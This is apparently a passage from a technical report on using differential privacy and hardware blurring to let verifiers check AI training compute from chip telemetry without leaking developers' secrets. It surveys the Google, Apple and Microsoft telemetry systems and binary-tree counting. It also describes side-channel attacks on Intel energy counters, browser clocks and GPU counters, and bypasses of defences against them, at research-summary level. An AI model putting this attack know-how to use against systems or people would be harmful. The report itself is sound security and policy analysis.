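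The improvement over group privacy is large, but the noisy statistics were not necessarily useful. Three of the five are averages, such as average age, and the other two are counts that cannot exceed 100. At ε = 0.2 the basic mechanism's error was already 177, more than any of the five could plausibly be, and the attack failed almost completely only at ε = 0.1. A larger dataset would not solve the problem, because the gap between two possible averages stays the same however many people or chips contribute to them.

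Noise may not be the best way to hide a single secret number. Lin and colleagues measure privacy by the chance that an attacker's best guess lands within a chosen distance of the secret, and they calculate the minimum distortion any method must cause to keep that chance low. Rounding the parameters of the data into bins usually came within a factor of three of this minimum, as long as the bins were small compared with the range of possible values. In experiments on real datasets, binning also did better than the alternatives they tried. A verifier who needs only one total therefore has good reason to consider the simple bins of the previous section.

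### The need for a list

Pufferfish and related frameworks require a list of secrets and assumptions about what the competitor knows, whereas ordinary differential privacy requires neither. They don't protect a secret that nobody listed, and a competitor who has hired one of the developer's engineers may hold beliefs that are not in Θ.

They can also fail badly when the software reports more than once. Bai and colleagues, who include Kifer, prove this with a contrived mechanism. In chip terms, suppose the secret is which of two designs the model has. The software publishes two complete logs, the first from a model of one design and the second from a model of the other. One is real and the other is a random fake. A reader cannot tell which is real, so the report reveals nothing about the secret and satisfies Pufferfish with ε = 0. But if the software reports again with a new fake, the reader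 can identify the real log because it appears both times, and so learns everything in it.

Most of these objections have fairly good replies. Bai and colleagues show that Pufferfish guarantees add up safely if the designer builds them from mechanisms that also satisfy differential privacy, with epsilon rescaled to allow for correlations in the data. The perverse mechanism does not qualify. Chen and Ohrimenko calculate how much wrong assumptions weaken the guarantee. If the real distributions differ from the assumed ones by at most λ, on a scale comparable to epsilon, ε rises to ε + 2λ, with a somewhat higher chance of failure. For example, an epsilon of 1 and a λ of 0.2 would give 1.4.

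Ordinary differential privacy also requires choosing secrets. *On Privacy and Confidentiality of Communications in Organizational Graphs* (2021) notes that it is a special case of Pufferfish, and a designer who makes one chip the unit of privacy has chosen a list of secrets that few developers would choose themselves. The same paper says an advantage of Pufferfish is that an expert in the data can write the list without being an expert in privacy. An AI developer can do this better than a Windows user can, because it knows what information its competitors would pay for.

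The developer cannot list a secret it does not have yet. If, on day 50, its engineers invent a better way to divide work among the chips, they can add it to the list for later reports, but the verifier will already have 50 days of logs that were not designed to hide it.

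## Repeated reports: how Google, Apple and Microsoft collect device telemetry

A training run lasts months, and a verifier may want a new report on it every day. Each further report on the same facts weakens the differential-privacy guarantee. Google, Apple and Microsoft faced this problem when they began collecting telemetry from phones and PCs, and each chose a different solution.

### How privacy losses add up

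Suppose a chip's software sends two reports about the same log, with fresh noise in each. The probability of any pair of reports is the product of their separate probabilities. Switching to a neighbouring log can change each probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can change the product by a factor of at most e^(2ε). For T reports, the limit is e^(Tε). Privacy researchers call this composition.

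A competitor learns very little from one report with ε = 0.1, but 90 daily reports have a combined epsilon of 9, which could raise the competitor's confidence from 50% to 99.99%. The total grows more slowly if the designer accepts a small chance that the guarantee fails. If that chance is one in a million, the total for 90 reports is about 6.

Composition gives an upper limit on the privacy lost over repeated reports, but an observer can get much of the way to that limit just by averaging the reports. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) illustrates this with randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s for sensitive questions such as "Are you a member of the Communist party?" Each person secretly tosses a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they toss again and let the second toss decide the answer. They give the true answer 75% of the time, which corresponds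 to an epsilon of ln 3, or about 1.1.

One "yes" proves little, because it may have come from the coin. But if someone answers the same question 100 times with fresh coins and says "yes" 75 times, the odds that the truth is "no" are about 1 in 7 × 10^23.

Randomised response uses the local model, in which each person or device adds noise to their data before sharing it. Users then don't have to trust the company that collects the data. Google, Apple and Microsoft all started with this model.

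### Google's stored answers

RAPPOR, which Google built for its Chrome browser, makes a device draw its random answer once and keep it. This is called memoisation. For a yes-or-no fact, with the settings that Google used in Chrome, it works as follows:

1. With probability 25%, the device stores the true answer. Otherwise it stores the result of a fair coin toss. It uses this stored answer in place of the truth from then on.
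2. For each report, the device adds fresh noise to the stored answer. It sends "yes" 75% of the time if the stored answer is yes, and 50% of the time if it is no.

An observer who averages enough reports can remove the fresh noise, but that recovers only the stored answer, which may be false. RAPPOR adds the fresh noise because its reports are usually long strings of bits, and a device that sent the same string every day would be easy to track.

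Google used the system to find out which homepages Chrome users had, because malicious software often changes this setting. The browser converted each address into 128 bits and applied both steps to every bit. By the formulas in the paper, one report had an epsilon of 0.53, and an unlimited number of reports about an unchanged homepage had a combined epsilon of about 2.

About 14 million people who had opted in sent reports each day. From these reports, Erlingsson and colleagues identified 31 unexpected homepages among 8,616 candidate addresses. They could detect an address only if more than about 14,000 people used it.

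Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that at an epsilon of ln 3, detecting a category that covers 1% of devices takes a million reports, and one that covers 0.1% takes 100 million. Even the largest AI clusters are small by this standard. Because the smallest detectable share shrinks with the square root of the number of reports, 100,000 chips could reveal only categories that cover about 3% of them or more.

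RAPPOR's guarantee also depends on the true value staying the same, or changing in a way unrelated to its earlier values. The paper's extreme example is a daily question about a person's age in days. The true answer changes every day, so the device can never reuse a stored response, and every response gives evidence about the same date of birth. The cumulative energy counter on an AI chip has much the same problem because it rises with every reading.

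When a value alternates between two levels, the device stores one answer for each level, and an observer who separates the odd reports from the even ones can learn both stored answers. The true levels stay uncertain, but the alternation itself may be visible. That is harmless for a browser setting, but a log of frequent chip readings could reveal the rhythm of a training run, which the developer wants to keep secret.

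### Apple's daily budget

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use local differential privacy, and the system grew to cover hundreds of millions of users, according to Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*. The system collected new words, emoji, searches and links into apps. To control repeated reports, Apple limited how many a device could send each day, but it did not at first publish the limits or the epsilon.

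In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered the software to find Apple's epsilon values. Each item had an epsilon of 1 or 2, well within the usual range, but the configuration files allowed several items a day: two new words at ε = 2 each, ten app links at ε = 1 each, and one emoji and one search at ε = 1 each. Together these gave a total ε of 16 a day. The link feature did not seem to exist yet on the Mac, so the real maximum there was 6. On an iPhone with iOS 10.1.1 it was 14.

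The device received a new allowance every day, and any unused part carried over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could type 20 in one day, in ten languages, and the device would report all of them within two days. There was no limit over the device's lifetime. Tang and colleagues also found that a test version of iOS 11 raised the daily total by at least 29.

According to Wired, Apple replied that users had to opt in, and disputed that it could link reports to a particular person. Apple later published its settings in *Differential Privacy*, which lists an epsilon of 4 for emoji and 2 for the types of health data that people edit, with one report a day for each. In the same document, Apple acknowledges that many reports from one user could in theory reveal that user's activity, but says that it attaches no identifiers to them and does not store IP addresses.

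The digital-rights group Access Now welcomed these protections but pointed out that they did not answer the criticism, because privacy loss, measured by epsilon, still had no long-term limit. Over 90 days, the emoji reports alone could add up to an epsilon of 360, far too large for a meaningful guarantee. Users were relying on Apple's promise not to link their reports, a promise that differential privacy should make unnecessary.

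Apple's defence would help an AI developer even less. Fleet Intelligence attaches a serial number to each chip's data, and a verifier would probably want serial numbers too, to check that no chips were missing. Even without them, all the reports would come from the same developer.

### Microsoft's one-bit reports

Microsoft's data on app use resembles chip telemetry more than homepages or emoji do, because each value is a counter measured in seconds that changes slightly from day to day. Ding and colleagues designed a system in which a device sends one bit in response to each request.

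Let x be the time spent in the app and m the most it could be. The device sends 1 with probability

1/(e^ε + 1) + (x/m) × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1),

and otherwise sends 0. With ε = 1, someone who never opened the app sends 1 with probability 27%, someone who used it half the time with probability 50%, and someone who used it constantly with probability 73%. The ratio of 73 to 27 is about 2.72, or e, as the definition requires.

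Microsoft's server can then reverse the formula for the whole population. If p is the share of devices that sent 1, the estimated average is

m × (p × (e^ε + 1) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

If 45.4% of devices send 1, for example, people used the app for 40% of the time on average.

A device that drew a new bit for every request would reveal its value after enough requests. Memoisation, in which the device reuses the same bit whenever a value repeats, doesn't solve this alone. Someone who uses an app for 3,600 seconds one day and 3,605 the next has two different values, so the device would draw a separate bit for each. Rounding to a fixed grid would make the values repeat, but could distort the average badly. If every device rounded its value to the midpoint of an hour-long range, people who all used an app for 61 minutes would appear to have used it for 90.

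Microsoft instead has each device choose its own rounding rule at random. In the simplest version, the device rounds every value x to either zero or the maximum, m. During setup, it draws a random number α between 0 and m, and from then on it rounds up whenever x + α is at least m. If m is six hours and α is two hours, the device rounds up when the person used the app for at least four hours. Another device's threshold might be 20 minutes. Across many devices, the share that round up matches the average use as a fraction of m, and Ding and colleagues prove that the rounding does not weaken their guarantee on the accuracy of the average.

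The device now needs to store only two bits, one for zero and one for the maximum. If a user's value always stays below their dividing line, the device sends the same bit every time, so a thousand reports reveal no more than a single report.

Memoisation still leaves moments of change visible. If a device has sent 0 for months and suddenly sends 1, the user's behaviour must have changed. Microsoft therefore flips each outgoing bit with a probability of 20%. Moving the change by one report then alters the likelihood of the data the server receives by a factor of at most 4, and moving it by two reports alters it by at most 16. This makes the exact moment uncertain, but a change that lasts for many reports is still easy to date roughly.

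Microsoft introduced the system with the Windows 10 Fall Creators Update, starting with users who test early versions. Devices reported every six hours with ε = 1. Random flips lower the ε of a single report, to 0.686 according to Ding and colleagues, although their formula yields about 0.57 for these settings.

### The test on three million users

The long-term guarantee is weaker than ordinary differential privacy because it protects users only among others with the same "behaviour pattern". Two people have the same pattern if their rounded values change on the same days, whatever the values are. In the paper's example, one person uses an app for 30 minutes on weekdays, two hours at weekends and six hours on holidays. Another uses it for four hours on weekdays, ten minutes at weekends and not at all on holidays. They will probably have the same pattern, so Microsoft would find it hard to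 tell them apart. If a pattern contains w distinct rounded values, the combined epsilon among users who share it is at most wε, however many reports they send.

Ding and colleagues measured how many people share a pattern, using records of how much three million people used two apps each day for 31 days. For each app, more than two million people had the simplest pattern, with the same rounded value throughout. Depending on how coarse the rounding was, between 1% and 5% of users had a pattern that at most one other person shared. Microsoft could see that these people behaved irregularly, but not exactly what they did.

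The researchers also used this data to test accuracy, repeating each estimate 3,000 times with samples of 300,000, one million and three million users. Their method had smaller errors than adding Laplace noise on each device, but with a flip rate of 10% the two were about equally accurate.

Microsoft's paper states that memoisation "violates differential privacy". The server can easily distinguish a user whose value keeps changing from one whose value is constant, however small epsilon is. Microsoft accepted this because a change in one bit does not show what the user was doing before or after.

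Memoisation leaks more when each report is longer. Suppose a device divides the range into 32 bins and stores a random string of 32 bits for each bin. Someone who knows the true bin on one day can tell when the device returns to that bin, because the same string appears again. A developer might reveal the true bin by announcing publicly that a run was down on a certain date. Microsoft reduces this leak by sending only a few bits, so that many bins produce the same response, but this makes a histogram much less precise. With one bit per device, 32 bins and ε = 1, the paper's bound on the largest error in any bin's share is 47 percentage points for 100,000 devices and 9 points for three million, at 95% confidence.

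### One bit per chip per day

Averages need far fewer devices than histograms. Ding and colleagues prove that with n devices, the error in the estimated average has a probability of at most δ of exceeding

m/√(2n) × (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) × √(ln(2/δ)).

Suppose each AI chip sends one bit a day about its average tensor-core activity, with ε = 1. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the error is at most 0.9% of the range for 100,000 chips and 9% for 1,000 chips.

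This is accurate enough for a verifier. If activity in the example run averages 40%, a single day's reports from all the chips would put it between about 39% and 41%. Reports from only 1,000 chips would give a range of 31% to 49%, which is still well above the 13% that the run needs to pass the threshold in 90 days. Activity is not quite the same as compute efficiency, but the verifier could allow for the difference.

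A competitor would learn the same average to the same precision, because a single developer's data isn't mixed with data from other developers. Lowering epsilon to 0.1 would widen the error for 100,000 chips to 8.6 points and make the estimate for 1,000 chips useless, because the error could cover most of the range.

Memoisation clearly helps when activity is steady. If activity stayed at 40% for 90 days, each chip would keep sending the same stored bit, so later reports would not narrow the estimate. If each report used fresh noise instead, averaging the reports would gradually cancel the noise.

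However, memoisation can make changes easier to measure than levels. Suppose the developer's engineers raise every chip's activity from 38% to 42%, and the software rounds to 0 or 100%, as Microsoft's does. About 4,000 of the 100,000 chips cross their dividing lines, and about 1,850 more chips send 1. The other 96,000 chips send the same bits both days, so their noise cancels when a competitor subtracts one day's total from the next day's. The competitor can measure the four-point gain to within about 0.2 points, although the level on either day is uncertain by almost one point.

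Fresh random flips at Microsoft's rate of 20% would widen that margin to about 1.3 points, still less than the gain itself.

One of Microsoft's results does carry over to AI chips. A person can spend at most six hours on all their apps in a six-hour period, so the apps' usage counters cannot all be high at once. Ding and colleagues show that reporting on all the apps together therefore has a total epsilon of at most ε + e^ε − 1, however many apps there are. For 20 apps with ε = 1, this bound is 2.72, whereas ordinary composition would give 20. The same bound would apply to the shares of time that a chip spends on different number formats, provided it uses only one at a time. It would protect a single chip's mix of formats, but not the average mix across the run.

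### Running totals and the binary tree

A verifier of compute thresholds needs a running total more than a daily average. Running totals create another composition problem, because the work done on day 1 counts toward all 90 daily totals. If the software adds fresh noise to each total, each report can have only 1/90 of the overall epsilon.

One alternative is to add noise to each day's figure once and sum the noisy figures. Each day then affects only one noisy number, but the error in the sum grows as the run goes on.

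The binary-tree method is a compromise between the two. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2010) and Chan, Shi and Song, in *Private and Continual Release of Statistics* (2010), introduced it independently. *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation* (2023) describes it as a tree with single days at the bottom, where each point above is the sum of the two directly below it. For 90 days, it needs partial sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 days. The software adds noise to each partial sum once and stores the result.

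Any running total is the sum of a few of these blocks. Since 90 = 64 + 16 + 8 + 2, the total on day 90 adds the blocks for days 1–64, 65–80, 81–88 and 89–90. Each day's figure is included in at most seven partial sums, one of each size, so each partial sum can use a seventh of the overall epsilon instead of a ninetieth.

The table compares the typical error (one standard deviation) in the final total under the three methods, all using Laplace noise and the same overall epsilon. Errors are in units of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that a change in one period can alter that period's figure.

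| Reports in 90 days | Fresh noise on every total | Noise on each period, then summing | Binary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (daily) | 127 | 13 | 20 |
| 2,160 (hourly) | 3,055 | 66 | 34 |
| 129,600 (every minute) | 183,282 | 509 | 68 |

For daily reports, the tree is less accurate than adding up noisy days. It becomes worthwhile with hourly reports and is far better with reports every minute. With Gaussian noise, the tree is more accurate even for daily reports, because the noise in each partial sum has to grow only by a factor of √7 instead of 7. Its typical error on day 90 is about 5.3 times the noise needed to protect one day's figure, compared with 9.5 times for adding up noisy days.

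*The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves that no differentially private method can make the largest error in a series grow more slowly than the tree does. For n reports, that error must grow at least as fast as (log n)² under ordinary differential privacy, which the tree achieves with Laplace noise. If the guarantee may fail with a small fixed probability, the rate is (log n)^1.5, which the tree achieves with Gaussian noise. This holds even if the software has the whole log before it publishes anything. A different method can still be more accurate for a particular number of reports, as summing noisy days is in the table, because the result concerns only the rate of growth.

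The tree protects one period's figure, such as the number of operations a chip performed on a particular day. For the example run, hiding such a figure at ε = 1 would give the final total a typical error of about 1.7 × 10^21 operations, less than 0.001% of the total. The verifier, and anyone calculating the run's average efficiency, would therefore have an almost exact count.

### Secure aggregation and trusted hardware

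In this form, the tree method requires a computer that receives the exact daily totals and then adds noise. The local model does not need one, but it is much less accurate. With one-bit reports at ε = 1, the error for 100,000 chips was up to 0.9 percentage points. If a trusted computer instead added Laplace noise to the exact average, with the same ε for each chip, the error would be at most 0.003 points at the same confidence level.

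*Frequency Estimation Under Multiparty Differential Privacy* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) treats the local model and the trusted computer as two ends of a scale. In the paper's model, several parties each hold some of the data and add noise to what they send. The local model is the case where each party holds one item, and the trusted computer is the case where one party holds everything. A server or a whole data centre could act as one of these parties and add noise on behalf of its chips.

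Apple found the local model too limiting for some purposes. *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* explains how Apple learns what people photograph at popular places, so that the Photos app can choose better cover pictures. With local noise alone, only the strongest patterns were visible, so Apple combined local noise with secure aggregation, which adds up values without revealing any of them.

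In a simple version, a phone whose value is 7 picks a random number, such as 52. It sends 52 to one server and −45 to another. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the phones, and adding the two totals gives the true total. Real systems use arithmetic in which each number a phone sends looks completely random, so neither server learns anything about a phone unless the two cooperate.

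Apple's phones flip some bits at random, then split the result between two servers. Each server adds its own noise, and the servers release a total only for groups of at least 150,000 devices, a minimum Apple set. The phones need less local noise because nobody sees an individual report. The system measured 4.5 million combinations of place and type of photo. Apple left an exact account of composition, the privacy loss across several such collections, to future work.

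Secure aggregation makes cheating harder to spot because nobody sees the individual values, so a phone could send an absurd one unnoticed. Apple uses Prio, a cryptographic check that lets the servers confirm that a hidden value has a valid form, though such a check cannot show that the value is true.

Apple still uses noisy answers from devices for some features. In 2025 it described how it randomly polls phones to find popular requests for Genmoji, its AI-generated emoji. Hundreds of people have to use the same term before Apple can see it.

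Google has moved much of the work into trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the server's owner should not be able to look into. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a phone encrypts its data and specifies which programs may process it. The decryption key stays inside the protected hardware, which releases it only to those programs. Attestation lets outsiders check that the code running there matches the code Google has published.

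*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in the Recorder app on Google's Pixel phones. A language model in the protected area sorts transcripts by topic, and the software adds noise before it releases the number of transcripts on each topic. In the example given, epsilon is 1 per user rather than per transcript. Google first used the underlying system in its keyboard app, Gboard.

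Researchers regularly find side channels that leak data from protected hardware. Gascón and Raykova therefore combine it with secure aggregation in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026). Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server can add the messages together without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, with noise added. Someone who breaks into the protected hardware still finds no individual data there. Google is introducing this system for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps detect unwanted content.

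Microsoft does not appear to have published a comparable account of what it uses now.

All these systems depend on the total being safe to reveal once it has enough noise to hide any one user. The total for a single developer's training run is not safe to reveal even with that noise, so secure aggregation would hide only the differences between chips.

### Pooling profiles from GPUs

*Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and NVIDIA, applies secure aggregation to GPUs. The system is meant to show chip designers how customers use their products. Each GPU occasionally measures a kernel and adds the result to a histogram, which might show how often the tensor cores were lightly or heavily used. The GPU then encrypts the histogram and sends it to a server through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address.

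The encryption has the property that multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum:

Enc(a) × Enc(b) = Enc(a + b).

The server can therefore combine histograms from many GPUs without reading them. Only the chip designer has the key, and it receives only the combined result. The protection depends on the designer and the server operator not working together.

The researchers tested their software on 32 GPUs and simulated a deployment on 100,000. In the simulation, one server costing about $6,000 a year was enough, programs slowed down by an average of 0.045%, and the system had data on more than 99% of the applications within eight hours. Collecting and combining telemetry from a fleet the size of the example run's therefore seems to take little money and barely slow programs down.

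McDougall and colleagues considered adding differential privacy, both in the local model and in a version that shuffles the reports to hide their senders. They rejected it because the noise damaged the detailed histograms too much in their experiments. But a verifier who needs only one total could tolerate far more noise than a chip designer who wants the shape of every distribution.

Penrose would protect a frontier AI developer poorly because it relies on many people running the same programs. It groups results by application, using the sequence of kernels to identify each one. If only one developer uses a particular set of kernels, the combined histogram is a detailed profile of that developer's work, even without the developer's name.

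## Hardware counters that were blurred to stop leaks

Chip and browser makers have made several counters coarser or noisier because attackers used them to learn secrets, mostly encryption keys and browsing habits. These cases show how well blurring holds up when skilled people try to get around it, which nobody appears to have tested on AI chip logs.

### Intel's energy readings

Intel processors keep running totals of the energy they use, through a feature called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL). The processor needs these totals to stay within its power limit, but until 2020 any program on a Linux computer could read them. In November 2020, *PLATYPUS*, by Lipp, Kogler and colleagues, showed that this access was enough to steal encryption keys.

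A processor's energy use depends slightly on the data it processes, because every bit that flips uses a little energy. The effect is usually too small to see in one reading, but Lipp and colleagues combined many readings and could often tell which instruction was running and roughly how many bits of a number were 1. They recovered keys from the Linux kernel and from an SGX enclave, Intel's version of a trusted execution environment. This took 26 hours on a quiet machine and 277 hours under realistic conditions. One of the counters changed every 50 microseconds, 20 times as often as Intel's documentation stated.

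Intel and the Linux developers closed the counters to ordinary programs. Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* states that such programs had no known need for them. This restriction did not protect enclaves, where the attacker may be the administrator, so Intel also began filtering the readings on machines that use SGX. It has since changed the filter twice.

| Year | Change to the readings | Difference from the unfiltered reading |
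|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Energy estimated from the chip's activity instead of measured | 0–50% over one second |
| 2021 | Random noise, with a change in update timing | Typically under 2% over one second, 5–15% over a tenth of a second |
| 2024 (many server chips) | Noise that grows with power draw | Possibly larger than before; no figure given |

In Intel's example, a program uses 169 joules with one input and 171 with another. With the filter on, either input may produce a reading from 165 to 185 joules.

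Most legitimate uses still worked under the 2021 version. A 2% error is small compared with the 5–10% by which unfiltered readings already vary at high power, and the processor still uses the exact value to control itself. Developers who measure the energy use of software lost more. Tarara writes in *RAPL, SGX and energy filtering* that they rely heavily on these counters, and describes the counters as "nerfed".

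*Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024), a survey of such attacks, reports that researchers later got past the filter by combining the energy readings with a separate type of processor flaw. With enough readings, the noise no longer protected the secret. Others avoided the counter by measuring running time. A processor slows down when it reaches its power limit, so differences in power become differences in running time. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes one such attack. Intel's filter does not affect it because the processor sets its speed from the unfiltered value. AI chips also slow down at their power limits, and Fleet Intelligence exports clock speed alongside power, so blurring only the power counter could leave some of the same information in the log.

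Noise of this size would do little to protect an AI developer. Suppose a chip draws 600 watts on average and its power swings by 100 watts either way during each six-second training step. A 2% error is only 12 watts, so one reading a second would clearly show the rhythm of the steps. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, they would also nearly cancel out over time, and 90 days of readings would give the chip's total energy use to within about 0.001%. Intel does not promise that the errors average zero, and the range in its example is centred on 175 joules, about 3% above the true figures. A verifier could tolerate a bias of that size.

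To the extent that Intel's filter works, it does so because a cryptographic key changes the energy reading only slightly, while a model's design and a run's efficiency change it much more.

### Browser clocks

A clock is also a counter, and a precise one lets a web page time its own operations. Recently used data reaches the processor faster than data from main memory, so small delays can reveal what other programs have been doing.

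*Hacky Racers* (2022) recounts how browser makers responded to such attacks. In 2015, after the first one, Chrome and Firefox coarsened their most precise clock to 5 microseconds. When researchers disclosed Spectre, a serious processor flaw, in early 2018, Firefox coarsened its clock further, to 2 milliseconds. Chrome also made its clock coarser and added jitter, a random shift in the readings. Both browsers then introduced site isolation, which keeps one website's secrets out of the memory that another website's code can reach. With that protection in place, they returned to 5 microseconds, with jitter in Chrome.

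Coarsening the browser's clock did not work very well. In 2017 Schwarz and colleagues built a timer inside the browser that was accurate to between 2 and 15 nanoseconds, hundreds of times finer than the official clock. A page can also measure time using other parts of the browser, and it can work out its position between two ticks of a coarse clock. For example, if the clock ticks every 5,000 nanoseconds and a page needs 3,200 nanoseconds of extra work after an event to reach the next tick, the event ended 1,800 nanoseconds after the previous tick.

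A reader of chip telemetry cannot add work to a developer's chips, but the run's own work eventually pushes the total past each bin edge. This is how daily labels revealed the example run's efficiency. Jitter makes the position of each tick uncertain, as a secret bin edge does.

Jitter slows browsing for ordinary users. *Deterministic Browser* (2017) measured noticeable page-loading delays in Tor Browser and Fuzzyfox, two browsers that used it.

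Later attacks needed no precise clock. *Prime+Probe 1, JavaScript 0* (2021) replaced the browser's clock with the duration of an internet address lookup, which gave a resolution of about 2 milliseconds on a local wired network and 70 milliseconds with a remote server. It also cites earlier work that counted how much a page could do between clock ticks. That method worked well with Tor's clock, which ticks only ten times a second.

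Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on shared servers, went further and froze the clock while a program was computing. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) bypassed this by getting the time from other computers. Three of the five outside timers it tested had a typical resolution finer than a millisecond, although network delays made individual readings unreliable.

AI data centres also have instruments outside the chip, such as the site's electricity meter, and no chip setting changes what that meter records. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues found the rhythm of training in this kind of signal. A competitor with access to the meter could use it instead of the blurred power counter. Blurring can still be worthwhile, but it protects the developer only against people who lack a better source, such as a competitor who has the telemetry but not the meter readings.

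### GPU counters after "Rendered Insecure"

GPUs had the same problem. *Rendered Insecure*, a 2018 paper that UC Riverside (2018) summarised for the public, showed that one program could spy on another that shared its GPU. The researchers used performance counters to estimate the number of neurons in a neural network's input layer. Their best classifier was right 89% of the time on layers of 64 to 65,536 neurons. The network was a small textbook one, far simpler than a modern language model.

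The same researchers measured how much blurring helped, using a counter of free GPU memory. A browser uses GPU memory as it draws a page, in a pattern that differs from site to site. The spying program could query the counter about 16,000 times a second, and a classifier used the readings to guess which of 50 popular websites someone was visiting. The researchers retrained the classifier for each defence so that it could adapt.

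When the program was limited to a few queries a second, the classifier still guessed right about 40% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. Rounding was more effective, cutting the figure to about 7% when the multiples were 8 megabytes, 64 times the size of the smallest pieces of memory the websites used (128 kilobytes). Rounding to 4 megabytes and also limiting queries cut it to nearly 4%.

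Limiting queries is a form of sampling, so the remaining readings stay exact. Rounding blurs every reading, but it worked here because the step was large compared with the differences between websites. On an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, steps of 8 megabytes would leave 10,000 possible readings, so each could reveal at most about 13 bits. Changing a model's width can alter memory use by gigabytes, so the steps would have to be far larger to hide that change.

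The experiment also suggests how much slow reporting can leak over a long time. Two cooperating programs could pass messages through the memory counter at about 4,000 bits a second. With two queries a second, the rate was only 2 bits a second, but over 90 days that would still add up to more than 15 million bits.

The researchers expected legitimate programs to get some use from the blurred memory figures but did not measure how much. They also did not test the defences on the performance counters.

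NVIDIA restricted access to its performance counters instead of blurring them. It rated the problem 2.2 out of 10 for severity, which counts as low, and released updated drivers in February 2019. Developers who try to use its profiling tools without permission now get an error message. NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* explains that either the system administrator or a recent driver has closed the counters to regular users. The restriction does not stop a data-centre operator from collecting telemetry, because the operator controls the permission.

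It did not close every counter either. *NVBleed* (2025) used counters of NVLink traffic to learn what other users were doing. In one test, a classifier tried to identify which 3D character another user's program was drawing. Even with one reading a second, it scored over 40% on a measure of accuracy where random guessing would score 2%. Rahman and Tajdari also collected their telemetry once a second, and Fleet Intelligence can export NVLink traffic.

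Blocking the NVLink counters looked like a workable defence against that method. The paper also considers restricting the GPU's precise clock, which its attacks use, but programmers need that clock to measure their own programs. Other recent attacks on shared GPUs time how long another program occupies the chip, without using any counters.

### Noise with a formal guarantee

None of these defences came with a proof. Xiao, Reiter and Zhang (2015), in *Mitigating storage side channels using statistical privacy mechanisms*, applied differential privacy to procfs, the part of Linux and Android that lets programs read statistics about one another, such as memory use. They added noise to the figures inside the operating system, before any program could read them.

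Their guarantee is a form of metric differential privacy, in which protection weakens with the distance between two logs. The distance, called d*, compares how two logs change from one reading to the next:

d*(x, x′) = Σ |(x_t − x_(t−1)) − (x′_t − x′_(t−1))|

The sum runs over all readings, and both logs start from zero. If one chip draws a steady 600 watts and another a steady 610, their logs differ only in the first step, so the distance is 10 however long the logs are. If the second chip instead alternates between 600 and 700 watts, starting at 600, each of the 89 changes in 90 readings adds 100, so the distance is 8,900.

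The method therefore hides a lasting difference in level far better than a difference in rhythm. It would hide an AI developer's compute efficiency better than the length of a training step. Unfortunately, a verifier needs to measure the level.

The noise is hard to average away because the software carries it over from earlier readings, using a method adapted from Chan, Shi and Song's work on running totals. To produce reading 90, the software takes the noisy version of reading 88, adds the true change since then, and adds a little fresh noise. Reading 88 is built from reading 80 in the same way, reading 80 from reading 64, reading 64 from reading 32, and so on, halving each time down to reading 1. All the readings from 64 to 127 therefore share the noise in reading 64. Averaging them removes the fresh noise but leaves the shared noise, which is typically about 3.7/ε.

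### Aegis

Lou, Chen and colleagues tried both this method and ordinary Laplace noise on processor counters in *Protecting Confidential Virtual Machines from Hardware Performance Counter Side Channels* (2024). A confidential virtual machine is a rented share of a server whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the cloud provider cannot read it. On AMD's version, the provider could still read the processor's counters.

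The researchers recorded four counters every millisecond for three seconds and could tell which of 45 websites a customer was visiting 98.6% of the time. They also ran 30 common neural networks on the processor and recovered the sequence of layers with 90.5% accuracy. They had trained their software on recordings of the same 30 networks, so an unusual design would be harder to recover. Even so, this is one of the closest experiments to a competitor reading an AI developer's logs.

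A customer cannot change the provider's counters, so the defence, Aegis, creates noise by running extra instructions, in amounts drawn from a suitable distribution. Laplace noise with ε = 1 cut the attacks' accuracy to a few per cent, which for websites was about the same as guessing. Websites took 3.2% longer to load and neural networks took 4.4% longer to run. The same percentage slowdown as for neural networks would add about four days to the example run.

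Extra instructions can only raise a count, so the researchers cut off the negative half of the noise. The counter therefore reads too high on average. Cutting off the noise also weakens the formal privacy guarantee, because a reading of 900 now means the true count was at most 900, whereas full Laplace noise would leave every count possible. An AI developer who used this approach would run pointless arithmetic, which would inflate the total that the verifier wants to know.

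Noise reduced the accuracy of the attack on neural networks more slowly than it did for the other attacks. The defence was also weaker when the researchers let the attacker train on noisy recordings. Laplace noise then needed a smaller epsilon, which means more noise, to work, though the d* method held up well. The researchers did not measure how much the extra noise would slow programs down, because they thought such an attacker unrealistic.

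Lou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could average the noise away by recording the same secret many times, but argue that a cloud provider cannot make a customer repeat it. A training run repeats it anyway, and averaging over the example run's 1.3 million steps would shrink independent noise by a factor of more than 1,100. Lou and colleagues suggest adding a fixed amount of noise for each secret, which is close to the memoisation that Google and Microsoft use.

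Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues say in *TEEcorrelate* that attackers can already bypass Aegis. A malicious provider can interrupt the customer's machine after every instruction, read the counters and discard the instructions that Aegis inserted. The bypass comes from *CounterSEVeillance*, in which Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues used unblurred counters to extract secrets from AMD's confidential machines. A verifier that receives only periodic reports could not bypass Aegis this way.

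Intel's newer confidential machines hide their counters from the provider completely, and Weissteiner and colleagues report that AMD plans to do the same.

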